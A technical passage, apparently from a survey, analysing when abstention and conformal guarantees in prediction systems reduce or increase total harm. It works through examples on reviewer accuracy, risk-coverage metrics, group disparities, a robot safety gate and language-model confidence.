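$$\Delta(x) = r(x)\,c_{\text{err}}(\hat y) - C_{\text{rev}}(x),$$

where $r(x)$ is the probability that the model is wrong, $c_{\text{err}}$ is the cost of that kind of error, and $C_{\text{rev}}$ covers the review and the reviewer's own expected mistakes. If reviewers have time for only $k$ cases, the cheapest policy hands over the $k$ cases with the largest savings, leaving out any whose saving isn't positive. For accuracy alone, the predicted break-even reviewer was right 93.05 per cent of the time, and the measured crossing lay between 90 and 95 per cent. By the identity, the model itself would have been right on about 93 per cent of the cases it handed over. A reviewer with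 90 per cent accuracy, which sounds respectable, would have made the system less accurate.

A reviewer's accuracy can also change with the mix of cases they receive. In a user study, *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that people were less accurate on whichever class made up most of their cases. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases may therefore not predict their accuracy on the mix that an abstaining agent sends them.

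### When abstention cannot raise total harm

The identity also shows that abstention cannot raise total harm if the fallback is harmless, no action has negative harm, and the remaining actions are unchanged. In that case $h_0$ is zero, so $h_0 - h$ is never positive. This holds for any abstention rule, including a random one, and it doesn't require exchangeability or a calibration set. For example, suppose a program drafts email replies for someone who would happily write them without help. When it abstains, the person writes the reply as usual, and no bad draft goes out.

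The condition that no action has a harm below zero fails if zero stands for the status quo and acting can improve on it. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) bound the probability that a rule treats someone who would have done better untreated. Under this definition, withholding treatment never counts as harm, even when the treatment would have saved the person. They describe an intervention that benefits 60 per cent of a group and harms the other 40 per cent by the same amount. Treating nobody meets any bound on harm, but for every 100 people it avoids 40 harms and loses 60 benefits of the same size.

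Someone who takes "do no harm" seriously may accept that trade, because injuring a patient and failing to help one are different kinds of wrong. Jin and Egami also reduce the loss by looking for the rule with the highest average welfare among those that meet the bound. But the bound does not limit total harm if that includes what people suffer because they were not treated.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a setting about as favourable to abstention as possible. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1, with no lower limit. An unnecessary abstention therefore loses at most one point, while a necessary one can prevent an arbitrarily large loss. Liaw and Plaut prove that if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret, meaning infinite expected loss compared with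 the best choices.

Constant abstention can do harm. Liaw and Plaut prove that when every input is far from familiar inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Acting might bring a reward of 1 every time or a catastrophe every time, and an agent that abstains never learns which. They assume a safe fallback because supervisors aren't always available, but that assumption fails when, for example, a fire alarm goes unanswered.

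Taking zero as the best possible outcome, the converse leaves two premises that can break. The common ways in which guaranteed abstention goes wrong relate to them as follows:

| What goes wrong | Premise that breaks |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts, a default manoeuvre causes an accident, or a reviewer errs | The fallback is harmless |
| Abstentions fall mostly on severe cases or on one group of people, for whom waiting costs most | The fallback is harmless, although the error rate on accepted cases may look excellent |
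| The agent chooses from a prediction set and takes a different action from its best guess | The remaining actions are unchanged |
| An abstention early in a task changes what the agent does later | The remaining actions are unchanged |
| New cases differ from the calibration cases | Neither premise by itself. The guaranteed rate may fail and the number of abstentions may jump, which raises total harm above that of plain prediction only if the fallback does harm or the actions change |

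### A price for abstaining instead of a target error rate

To make total harm as small as possible, an agent can apply the identity one case at a time and abstain whenever the fallback has the lower expected harm. This is Chow's rule, published in 1970. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state it for any loss $\ell$. The smallest expected loss that any action can achieve on case $x$ is

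$$r^*(x) = \min_{\hat y} \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ell(y, \hat y),$$

and the agent abstains when $r^*(x)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the loss from abstaining. If the two are equal, either choice is optimal.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes and a loss of 1 for any error. If abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the agent acts when it puts the probability of the positive class above 0.8 or below 0.2, and abstains in between. If abstaining has a loss of 0.5 or more, the agent has no reason to abstain, because a coin toss would be wrong only half the time. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) makes the same point.

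Using a fixed $\varepsilon$ means assuming that the fallback does the same harm in every case. When the fallback is a person, a better rule compares the person with the model on each case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) derives the optimal rule for an expert whose reliability changes over time. If all errors are equally harmful, the system hands over a case when the expert is at that moment at least as likely to be right as the model's most probable label. The system might therefore send a scan to a radiologist in the morning but leave the same scan to the model near the end of the radiologist's long shift.

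In the alarm example, this can be very different from abstaining on low confidence. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real. Ignoring it has an expected harm of $100p$, and responding has an expected harm of $1-p$. Suppose the reviewer misses 10 per cent of emergencies and makes no needless responses, and the time spent on each alarm counts as 0.2 points of harm. Review then has an expected harm of $10p + 0.2$, which makes it the best option only when $p$ is between about 0.2 and 7.3 per cent. Below that range the agent should ignore the alarm, and above it the agent should send help itself.

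At $p = 0.5$ the predictor is as uncertain as it can be, so a confidence threshold would make it abstain. But sending help loses 0.5 points in expectation, while review loses 5.2. Ambiguity alone is not enough reason to abstain. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) recommends deferring when the labels are ambiguous "in a way that favors the expert".

Under Chow's rule, the agent never gains by abstaining if abstaining means that nobody responds. No response has an expected harm of $100p$, the same as ignoring the alarm, which the agent can already do. More generally, a fallback that repeats one of the agent's own options can't beat the best of those options. Chow's rule compares the fallback with the best action, while plain prediction acts on the most probable label. At $p = 0.3$, plain prediction ignores the alarm, for an expected harm of 30 points, although sending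 help would have an expected harm of only 0.7. An agent can therefore get some of the benefit that people credit to abstention by choosing actions by their expected harm.

Guaranteed methods usually start from a target error rate instead of assigning a loss to the fallback. Franc and colleagues prove that, when the probabilities are known, the optimal rule under both approaches is to act when the expected loss is below a threshold and abstain when it is above. If the fallback is assigned a loss, the threshold equals that loss. With a target selective risk, the threshold is set so that the average loss over all accepted cases reaches the target, so it depends on which other cases arrive.

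Suppose the target error rate is 1 per cent, and the predictor is never wrong on easy cases and wrong 10 per cent of the time on hard ones. With 90 easy cases and 10 hard ones, the agent can accept everything, because one expected error in 100 meets the target. With 40 easy cases and the same 10 hard ones, accepting everything would give a 2 per cent error rate. The optimal rule then randomly accepts each hard case with a probability of 44 per cent, even though the hard cases and the fallback are the same in both situations.

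If the fallback errs on 5 per cent of hard cases, and its errors are no worse than the agent's, an agent following Chow's rule hands over every hard case in both situations. If the fallback errs on 20 per cent, the agent hands over none. The target can therefore lead to too few abstentions or too many. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* warns that a system that accepts few cases can meet its risk cap trivially while its abstentions do more harm than its answers do good.

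There are still good reasons to use a target instead of a penalty for abstaining. A penalty aims to minimize total harm, but someone has to put errors and abstentions on one scale, and Franc and colleagues note that this is difficult when the two harms have different units. It also requires accurate probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when confidence scores are inexact estimates from data. An overconfident predictor underestimates its expected loss and acts when it should hand over, and nothing in the rule corrects this. Conformal guarantees hold even when the scores are bad, but meeting a target can leave total harm higher than necessary.

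In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study when language models should stop during long reasoning. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and stopping early earns a fixed reward for the fallback, such as a person or a stronger model. The model stops as soon as the expected reward from continuing falls below the fallback's. They prove that this rule never does worse on average than carrying on, if the expected reward is known exactly. A rule that waits can do better still, because some unpromising attempts recover. In practice, they use a small network to estimate the expected reward from the model's internal activations.

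Their results on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, illustrate how much work the fallback may have to do:

| Per 100 problems | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no abstention | 16 | 43 |
| Share right among the 10 answered, with 90 abstentions | 64% | 91% |
| Right answers, with 90 abstentions | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Share of the 90 that the fallback must solve to break even | 11% | 38% |

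The remaining answers are far more reliable, and wrong answers fall from 84 to about 4 for Phi-3 and from 57 to about 1 for Qwen2.5. Abstention is clearly safer here if a wrong answer is much worse than none, even without a fallback. But if only right answers count, the fallback for Qwen2.5 has to solve more than a third of the problems the model abstained on to make up for the right answers lost.

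### When calibration loosens a stricter threshold

The uncalibrated threshold needs a separate comparison, because it also abstains. Suppose the calibrated threshold is the more permissive of the two, and the agent takes the same action under either whenever it accepts. The two agents then differ only on the extra cases that the calibrated one accepts:

$$H_{\text{calibrated}} - H_{\text{hand-set}} = E[(g_{\text{calibrated}} - g_{\text{hand-set}})(h - h_0)].$$

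Calibration raises total harm if acting on those extra cases does more harm than the fallback would.

Conformal risk control tends to produce such extra cases because it picks the most permissive threshold within the risk limit. In another invented example, a software agent has 1,000 calibration actions and a limit of $\alpha = 1$ per cent for unsafe actions that it executes. The method then allows nine unsafe actions in the calibration set, whereas a threshold that a cautious engineer had set by hand allowed three. With the calibrated threshold, the agent executes 60 more actions, including the six additional unsafe ones. If an unsafe action counts as 100 points of harm and asking the user to confirm counts as 1, those 60 actions add 600 points and avoid 60. The calibrated threshold does less total harm only if each interruption counts as more than 10 points.

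Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method leaves little of the budget unused. For independent calibration cases and losses without sudden jumps at any fixed threshold, the expected loss is at least

$$\alpha - \frac{2B}{n+1}.$$

With 1,000 cases and a maximum loss of 1, that is 0.8 per cent out of the permitted 1 per cent. The exception is an agent that meets its budget without ever abstaining. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) develops a procedure that uses budget the standard method leaves over.

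A guarantee that holds with stated confidence gives a more conservative threshold, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes. For the software agent, an exact binomial test at 90 per cent confidence would allow five unsafe actions, which is still more than the engineer's three.

One reply is that the user chose the budget, so someone who asks for 1 per cent and gets just under it has no grounds to complain about the method. The agent also now takes 60 extra actions without interrupting anyone. A user who wants no more than three unsafe calibration actions can set $\alpha$ to 0.4 per cent. The engineer's three in 1,000 is also only an observed rate, and at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as about 0.8 per cent.

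This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show that switching to the calibrated threshold makes the agent safer. People often choose a round number for the budget, such as 1 or 5 per cent, without considering the fallback. The switch can therefore increase harm, even though the new agent has a guarantee and the old one had none.

Calibration can also tighten a threshold, and tends to do so where the predictor is weak. The phone gate of Feng and colleagues, which let through more harm than five hand-set thresholds, normally relies on a component that fixes the user's goal and treats on-screen text as untrusted. With that component switched off, the hand-set thresholds let through harmful actions in 4.84 to 6.51 per cent of cases, mostly above the 5 per cent budget. The calibrated threshold dropped from 0.952 to 0.378, stricter than all five, and let through harmful actions in 4.19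 per cent of cases.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, observed both effects in one experiment. Three language models debated multiple-choice questions, and the system averaged their probabilities. It then either answered or passed the question to a person. One version used split conformal prediction with 95 per cent set coverage. The other answered only if the top probability was at least 0.95. The comparison covers questions on which all three models ended up agreeing, rightly or wrongly:

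| Share passed to a person | Conformal, when the models were wrong | Hand-set, when wrong | Conformal, when the models were right | Hand-set, when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 60.0% | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| Law | 97.5% | 88.3% | 95.9% | 75.3% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 79.4% | 31.9% | 26.8% |

In mathematics, the models were right about 94 per cent of the time, so the top answer alone nearly achieved 95 per cent coverage and the conformal version rarely abstained. It caught 4 of the 35 cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer, while the hand-set threshold caught 21. In law, the models were much weaker, and the conformal version abstained on almost everything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simple thresholds do about as well overall. They see the advantages of conformal prediction as the coverage guarantee and the list of plausible answers that the person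 receives.

The identity gives the reviewer accuracy at which the two thresholds are equally safe in each subject, if all errors are equally harmful and reviewing uses no resources. In mathematics, the hand-set threshold abstained on 53 more questions than the conformal version, and the models were wrong on 17 of them. The hand-set threshold is therefore safer if the reviewer gets more than 68 per cent of those questions right. In law, the conformal version abstained on 86 more questions, and the models were wrong on 15 of them, so it is safer only if the reviewer gets more than 83 per cent of them right.

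## What risk-coverage curves show and what they hide

The calibrated threshold on the phone gate and the five hand-set ones divide the same ranked list of actions at different points. A risk-coverage curve shows the result of every possible threshold by plotting selective risk against the acceptance rate, or coverage. Conformal risk control and learn-then-test pick a point on the curve, but they can't change its shape, which depends on the predictor and on how well its confidence score ranks the cases.

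Geifman and El-Yaniv write that the risk-coverage curve can specify a selective classifier's "entire performance profile". That is true only if all errors are equally harmful and abstentions do no harm.

### A curve from ten cases

Suppose two invented programs each handle ten cases and happen to give the same ten confidence scores. Program A is wrong on its most confident case and its least confident one. Program B is wrong on its fourth, fifth and sixth. Lowering the threshold one case at a time gives both curves:

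| Threshold | Acceptance rate | A: selective risk | A: joint risk | B: selective risk | B: joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 30% | 33.3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.92 | 40% | 25% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.88 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.83 | 60% | 16.7% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.76 | 70% | 14.3% | 10% | 42.9% | 30% |
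| 0.70 | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 37.5% | 30% |
| 0.61 | 90% | 11.1% | 10% | 33.3% | 30% |
| 0.52 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Average | | 30.3% | 11% | 25.9% | 18% |

The usual way to summarise a curve in one number is the area under it, or AURC. With $n$ cases it is the average selective risk over the $n$ possible thresholds. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose averaging the joint risk instead, which gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. If $E_k$ is the number of errors among the $k$ most confident cases, then

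$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E_k}{k}, \qquad \mathrm{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E_k}{n}.$$

Lower is better for both AURC and AUGRC. Program B has the better AURC, at 25.9 per cent against 30.3 for program A. Yet B makes three errors and A makes two, and B has the higher selective risk at every acceptance rate from 50 per cent up. B's confidence also ranks the cases worse. A randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 43 per cent of the time for B and 50 per cent for A. A has the better AUGRC, at 11 per cent against 18 for B.

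This is the flaw that Traub and colleagues set out to repair. A confident error enters the selective risk at nearly every threshold, and at strict thresholds there are few other cases to dilute it. A's single most confident error contributes 29.3 of its 30.3 points. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the exact weight. AURC is an average of the losses in which each case has the weight

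$$-\ln(1-G),$$

where $G$ is the share of cases with the same or lower confidence. The weight grows without limit towards the top of the ranking. In a test set of 1,000, an error on the most confident case counts as much as about 11 errors in the middle. In AUGRC it counts as much as two.

AUGRC also has a simple meaning in large samples. It is half the probability that, of two randomly chosen cases, the more confident one is an error. With accuracy $a$, and with $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$ as the probability that a right answer outranks a wrong one,

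$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

AUGRC always falls when accuracy improves and ranking quality stays the same, or when ranking quality improves and accuracy stays the same. AURC does not always do so. On photographs from CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that AURC preferred the less accurate and worse-ranked of two methods. The more accurate method made 446 errors, but four very confident ones produced the first four peaks of its curve. Both methods made their most confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled photographs. In a benchmark of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

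Still, AURC ranks program B higher, and an agent that acts only on its most confident 30 per cent of cases would do better with B, which makes no errors there. An agent runs at one threshold, while both areas average over many that it will never use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) makes this point about the error rate on critical classes. In its example, a policy that does better than another at acceptance rates of 50 to 70 per cent but worse at 80 can have the better area and still be the worse choice for a system that runs at 80.

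*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compares the better of two networks with an ensemble that averages both, using 917 images of cervical cells to be classified as normal or abnormal. The ensemble's AURC was 0.0022, about half the single network's 0.0045. The ensemble made no errors on its most confident 72.8 per cent of images, compared with 18.3 per cent for the single network. Over all the images, however, the ensemble called 14 abnormal cells normal, while the single network did so for 10.

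Under plain prediction, the ensemble misses slightly more disease, though a difference of four cells could easily be chance. If it abstains on its least confident 28 per cent, all 14 missed cells go to a cytologist, and the ensemble is probably the safer system. Albzour and Lam found that cut-off on the test images, so it might not work as well on new ones. The ensemble's confidence values were also further from its true accuracy, which matters for a threshold set by hand but not for a conformal one.

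### Fewer errors, as many severe ones

Neither area distinguishes between kinds of error when the loss is 1 for every mistake, as it usually is. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions under plain prediction and makes 45 minor errors and 5 severe ones. It then starts to abstain on the 200 least confident cases, which removes 40 of the minor errors and none of the severe ones. The last column shows what abstaining on 200 random cases would do on average:

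| | Plain prediction | Abstains on the 200 least confident | Abstains on 200 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Minor errors | 45 | 5 | 36 |
| Severe errors | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Selective risk | 5% | 1.25% | 5% |
| Severe errors per action | 0.5% | 0.625% | 0.5% |
| Harm from actions (1 point per minor error, 100 per severe) | 545 | 505 | 436 |

The error rate falls by three quarters, to 1.25 per cent, so the agent meets a 2 per cent cap on selective risk that plain prediction exceeds. But it makes as many severe errors as before, and they make up a larger share of its actions. The lower error rate is therefore not a reason to relax checks on the agent's actions.

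More worryingly, the confidence score is worse than random abstention at finding harm, although it is very good at finding errors. The 20 per cent of cases it flags contain 80 per cent of the errors but only 40 of the 545 points of harm, while a random 200 cases would contain 109 points on average. By the identity for total harm, abstaining on the flagged cases reduces total harm only if the fallback does less than 0.2 points of harm per case.

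One remedy is to plot harm against coverage. Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to accept any loss, so a developer can assign a loss of 100 to a severe error and 1 to a minor one. AUGRC then measures the harm from the agent's actions, averaged over thresholds, but not the harm from the fallback.

Another remedy is a separate curve for the severe cases. *Not Just How Much, But Where* defines the error rate among the severe cases that the agent keeps. The severe-case miss rate differs because its denominator also includes the severe cases left to the fallback. In the hospital example, the program acted on 30 of the 40 collapsed lungs and mistreated 18, which is 60 per cent of those it kept and 45 per cent of all of them. A system can therefore raise its error rate on kept cases without mistreating any more patients, by abstaining on severe cases it would have got right.

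In real data too, an uncertainty score can rank errors well without triaging patients well. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) compared three scores for deciding which ultrasound images a radiologist should review. Two of the scores ranked errors better than the third by both AURC and AUGRC, but none was consistently best for the triage outcomes. With the third score, which measures disagreement within an ensemble, the system suggested no biopsy for 443 of 5,000 images. Fourteen of those images showed malignant nodules, which is 0.4 per cent of all the malignant images but about 3 per cent of the no-biopsy suggestions.

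### Confident errors in one group

A confidence score can systematically rate severe errors as safe. Doctors usually treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained to find the fluid on X-rays can learn to look for the tube instead. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed or treated. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) studies how abstention affects such groups.

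Their argument uses the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. (Confidence here is on a scale where 0 means a coin toss.) With a threshold $\tau$, the agent is right on cases with a margin of at least $\tau$, wrong on those at $-\tau$ or below, and abstains in between. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the margin, accuracy on the accepted cases is

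$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}.$$

Raising the threshold widens the band of abstention equally on both sides of zero, so the accuracy depends on how fast the two tails shrink. If the margins form a bell curve centred above zero, the tail of wrong answers shrinks proportionally faster, and accuracy rises. If the centre lies below zero, the tail of right answers shrinks faster, and accuracy falls. For three groups with normal distributions, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 1, the formula gives:

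| Average margin in the group | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Abstention makes the agent less accurate on the last group. It helps the middle group, but the gap between that group and the first widens from 24 to 27 points. Jones and colleagues prove that 50 per cent accuracy separates the groups that abstention helps from those it harms, for a broad family of symmetric distributions in which the logarithm of $F$ is concave below the mean.

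To study gaps between groups, they also compare the agent with a reference agent that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spreads its abstentions without regard to group. They prove that if two groups' margins have the same log-concave shape and differ only by a shift, the real agent never does better than the reference on the worse group, at any threshold.

In experiments on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, abstention raised average accuracy every time. An overall risk-coverage curve would show that average but not the differences between groups. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour and gender was the misleading cue, accuracy on the worst group fell as the agent abstained more. On sentence pairs, when the agent answered only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent on the worst group and from 77 to 95 per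 cent on the second-worst. On chest X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

Jones and colleagues found that a different training method partly fixes this. When they trained models to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst, the groups had similar accuracies before any abstention, and abstention then helped the worst group too. The method needs group labels during training, which aren't always available.

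They left the harm from abstaining, and its distribution, to later research. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines both. It argues that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so those groups receive more of the abstentions, and that handing cases to people is "far from a neutral fix". *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that most methods check fairness only for coarse groups and can penalise a small subgroup because there is little data about it. Its method supplements the evidence about a small subgroup with evidence from the larger groups that contain it, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. Another response is to give each group a separate guarantee, which requires enough calibration data in every group.

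### Calibration cannot repair a bad ranking

For a fixed predictor, the best curve any score could achieve is that of an oracle that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. With this oracle, a model that is right on 90 per cent of cases could accept 90 per cent without an error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a real curve with the oracle's and bound the shortfall by five terms: noise in the labels, limits of the model, ranking error, sampling noise, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the data.

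The usual calibration methods do little to reduce the ranking error. Temperature scaling, for example, uses a single factor to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. This can make predictions with a stated confidence of 0.9 correct 90 per cent of the time, but it rarely changes which of two cases has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot get better rankings from methods that use more information about the input or combine several models.

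Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, derive a formula that makes the role of the ranking explicit. For a fixed model with error rate $r_0$ under plain prediction, the selective risk at acceptance rate $c$ is

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0 - (1-c)\,d}{c},$$

where $d$ is the share of the abstentions that would have been errors. Across three language models and three sets of factual questions, $d$ averaged 59 per cent with a simple confidence score and 85 per cent with a stronger one, at the same acceptance rates. Matching the rates matters, because otherwise the more reticent model can look better merely for having answered less.

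The formula also applies to severe errors alone. In the example with 1,000 actions, $d$ is 20 per cent for all errors, which gives the selective risk of 1.25 per cent. For severe errors, $d$ is zero, so their rate becomes 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 per cent. To lower total harm, a score should rank cases by the expected reduction in harm from handing them over, rather than by the chance of an error.

A model's stated confidence may not be lower on its wrong answers than on its right ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, asked 20 language models 524 questions, and after each answer asked whether they would keep or withdraw it and whether they would bet on it. For the 14 models that passed a check on these responses, accepting only the 70 per cent of answers with the highest confidence raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average. Gemini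 3.1 Pro was as accurate on the answers it withdrew as on those it kept.

DeepSeek-R1 had its confidence upside down. It was right on 25.3 per cent of the answers it kept and 98.6 per cent of those it withdrew, so accepting only its most confident tenth would cut accuracy from 85.3 to 11.3 per cent. The signal is in fact very informative, and an engineer with labelled data could simply reverse it. The standard calibration methods would not do so. They would only look for a threshold that meets the target with the score as given. (The results come from one benchmark and one way of asking.)

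### BOKBO: a robot whose confidence measured added noise

Some robot controllers generate several candidate movements and carry out the one that a scoring model rates highest, even if all of them are dangerous. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) adds the option to abstain. In its simulations a robot arm moves groceries, and a safety violation mostly means using far more force than expert demonstrations of the task needed. Without abstention, 8.6 per cent of actions were violations.

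Two signals of uncertainty are available with no extra model: the controller's confidence in its chosen movement, and the disagreement among the candidates. Singh and colleagues compared them with a small network trained to predict violations from camera images, the proposed movement and the task. In these rank correlations, the size matters and not the sign:

| Score | With violations, candidates made by adding noise | With the amount of noise added | With violations, candidates sampled from the controller |
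|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's confidence | −0.053 | 0.981 | −0.247 |
| Disagreement among candidates | −0.007 | 0.984 | −0.198 |
| Learned predictor | −0.380 | 0.143 | −0.401 |

The system made its candidates by adding random noise to one movement. More noise spreads the candidates further apart, so the two signals that needed no training measured the amount of noise and were almost useless as measures of danger. When the controller's own randomness produced the candidates instead, both signals became somewhat useful, though less so than the learned predictor.

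The guarantee has a gap of its own. The calibration rule looks for a threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{s_i \le \tau,\ v_i = 1\} \le \varepsilon - \frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $s_i$ is the predicted danger of calibration action $i$ and $v_i$ is 1 for a violation. The sum counts actions that are both executed and unsafe, and divides them by all calibration actions. That is joint risk. The theorem, however, states that

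$$P(v = 1 \mid \text{execute}) \le \varepsilon,$$

which is selective risk. The proof only cites the standard argument for conformal risk control, and that argument bounds the joint risk. With the 80 per cent acceptance rate in the main experiment, a 5 per cent cap on joint risk allows a selective risk of 6.25 per cent. CORA's formula and description differ in the same way, but here the mismatch is in a theorem.

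The tests with the free signals show the difference between limiting violations as a share of all actions and as a share of executed ones. If a score is unrelated to danger, the rule can execute about half of all actions and keep violations within 5 per cent of the total, while 8.6 per cent of the executed actions are violations. The theorem is supposed to hold for any score. Yet the violation rate among executed actions stayed within a 5 per cent limit on only 15 per cent of random data splits for the controller's confidence and 12 per cent for the disagreement, compared with 86 per cent for the learned predictor. Even a correct guarantee on average would allow some splits to exceed the limit, but hardly as many as with the free signals.

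The learned predictor made the robot's actions safer. With the calibrated rule, 3.1 per cent of executed actions were violations at an 80 per cent acceptance rate. An ordinary threshold chosen on held-out data, with the same predictor and no guarantee, did almost as well, with 3.4 per cent at a 79 per cent acceptance rate. Most of the improvement over 8.6 per cent therefore came from the predictor's score. The calibrated rule was more consistent, which is an advantage for someone who calibrates once before deploying the robot. Its reported range reached 6.1 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for the ordinary threshold.

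These figures describe only the actions the robot takes. Based on the rates, roughly 60 of the 86 violations per 1,000 actions come from the 200 it declines, so almost any cautious fallback would do less harm than taking those actions. Singh and colleagues leave the choice of fallback to future tests on real robots.

### Language models that repeat the same wrong answer

Many abstention methods for language models, like that of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, rely on agreement among sampled answers. A common measure of agreement is semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning and is zero when they all mean the same thing. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. On trivia questions, many of Qwen3-4B's answers had zero entropy, and they included both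 correct and invented ones.

No threshold can separate cases that have the same score. Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions have zero entropy, and the model gets 60 of those 300 wrong and has a higher error rate on the rest. The agent must accept all 300 or none, so its selective risk can't go below 20 per cent unless it abstains on every question. Learn-then-test with a 15 per cent cap on selective risk would, with high probability, return no threshold.

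Phillips and colleagues saw such a floor with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. They chose each threshold so that the error rate on calibration data met a target. For targets of 15 per cent or less, the entropy-based scores produced error rates on new questions well above it.

Their remedy is to add a second score from a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct. Neither score is always the better one. On the trivia questions, these were the probabilities that a wrong answer received a higher risk score than a right one:

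| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

The combined score generally improved the risk-coverage curve and brought actual error rates closer to the target. The main exception was semantic entropy on the hardest set, open-ended medical questions, where adding the probe did not reliably bring the error rate closer to the target. The models were small and the answers short, so larger models may fail differently. The probe also needs training answers labelled right or wrong, so even a perfect probe would treat a harmless slip and dangerous medical advice as the same mistake.

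## When a valid prediction set leads to a worse action

Set coverage also treats every mistake alike, so a 90 per cent guarantee counts a set that leaves out a cancer the same as one that leaves out a cold. An agent that uses the set to choose among several actions, some of them precautions, may therefore ignore a danger that its own predictor gives a substantial probability.

### Two rules for the same patient

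Suppose a predictor gives a patient a probability of 0.93 for a benign condition and 0.07 for a severe one. Doing nothing has a loss of 0 if the condition is benign and 100 if it is severe. A precaution, such as a follow-up test, has a loss of 5 either way.

The usual way to act on a prediction set $C(x)$ is the max-min rule, which picks the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the labels in the set:

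$$a_{\text{set}}(x) = \arg\min_a \max_{y \in C(x)} \ell(a,y)$$

The Bayes action minimises the expected loss under the predicted probabilities instead:

$$a_{\text{Bayes}}(x) = \arg\min_a \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ell(a,y)$$

A 90 per cent set can hold only the benign label, and the two rules then disagree:

| Action | Worst loss within the set {benign} | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.07 × 100 = 7 |
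| Take the precaution | 5 | 5 |

Under the max-min rule, the agent does nothing, but the Bayes action is to take the precaution. If the probabilities are right, 70 of 1,000 such patients are severe cases, so doing nothing causes 7,000 points of harm in total and taking the precaution causes 5,000. The set is still valid because it contains the true condition for 930 of the 1,000. With plain prediction, the agent would also do nothing, so the guarantee neither raises nor lowers the harm. The agent could have reduced the harm by comparing expected losses, but the set leaves out the 0.07 probability of a severe case, which is necessary for that comparison.

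In the hospital example, a label enters the prediction set only if its probability is at least 0.38, regardless of the loss from overlooking it. The precaution is worth taking once the probability of "severe" reaches 0.05. When that probability is between 0.05 and 0.38, an agent following the max-min rule skips a precaution it should take. At 0.37, the agent accepts an expected loss of 37 to avoid a loss of 5.

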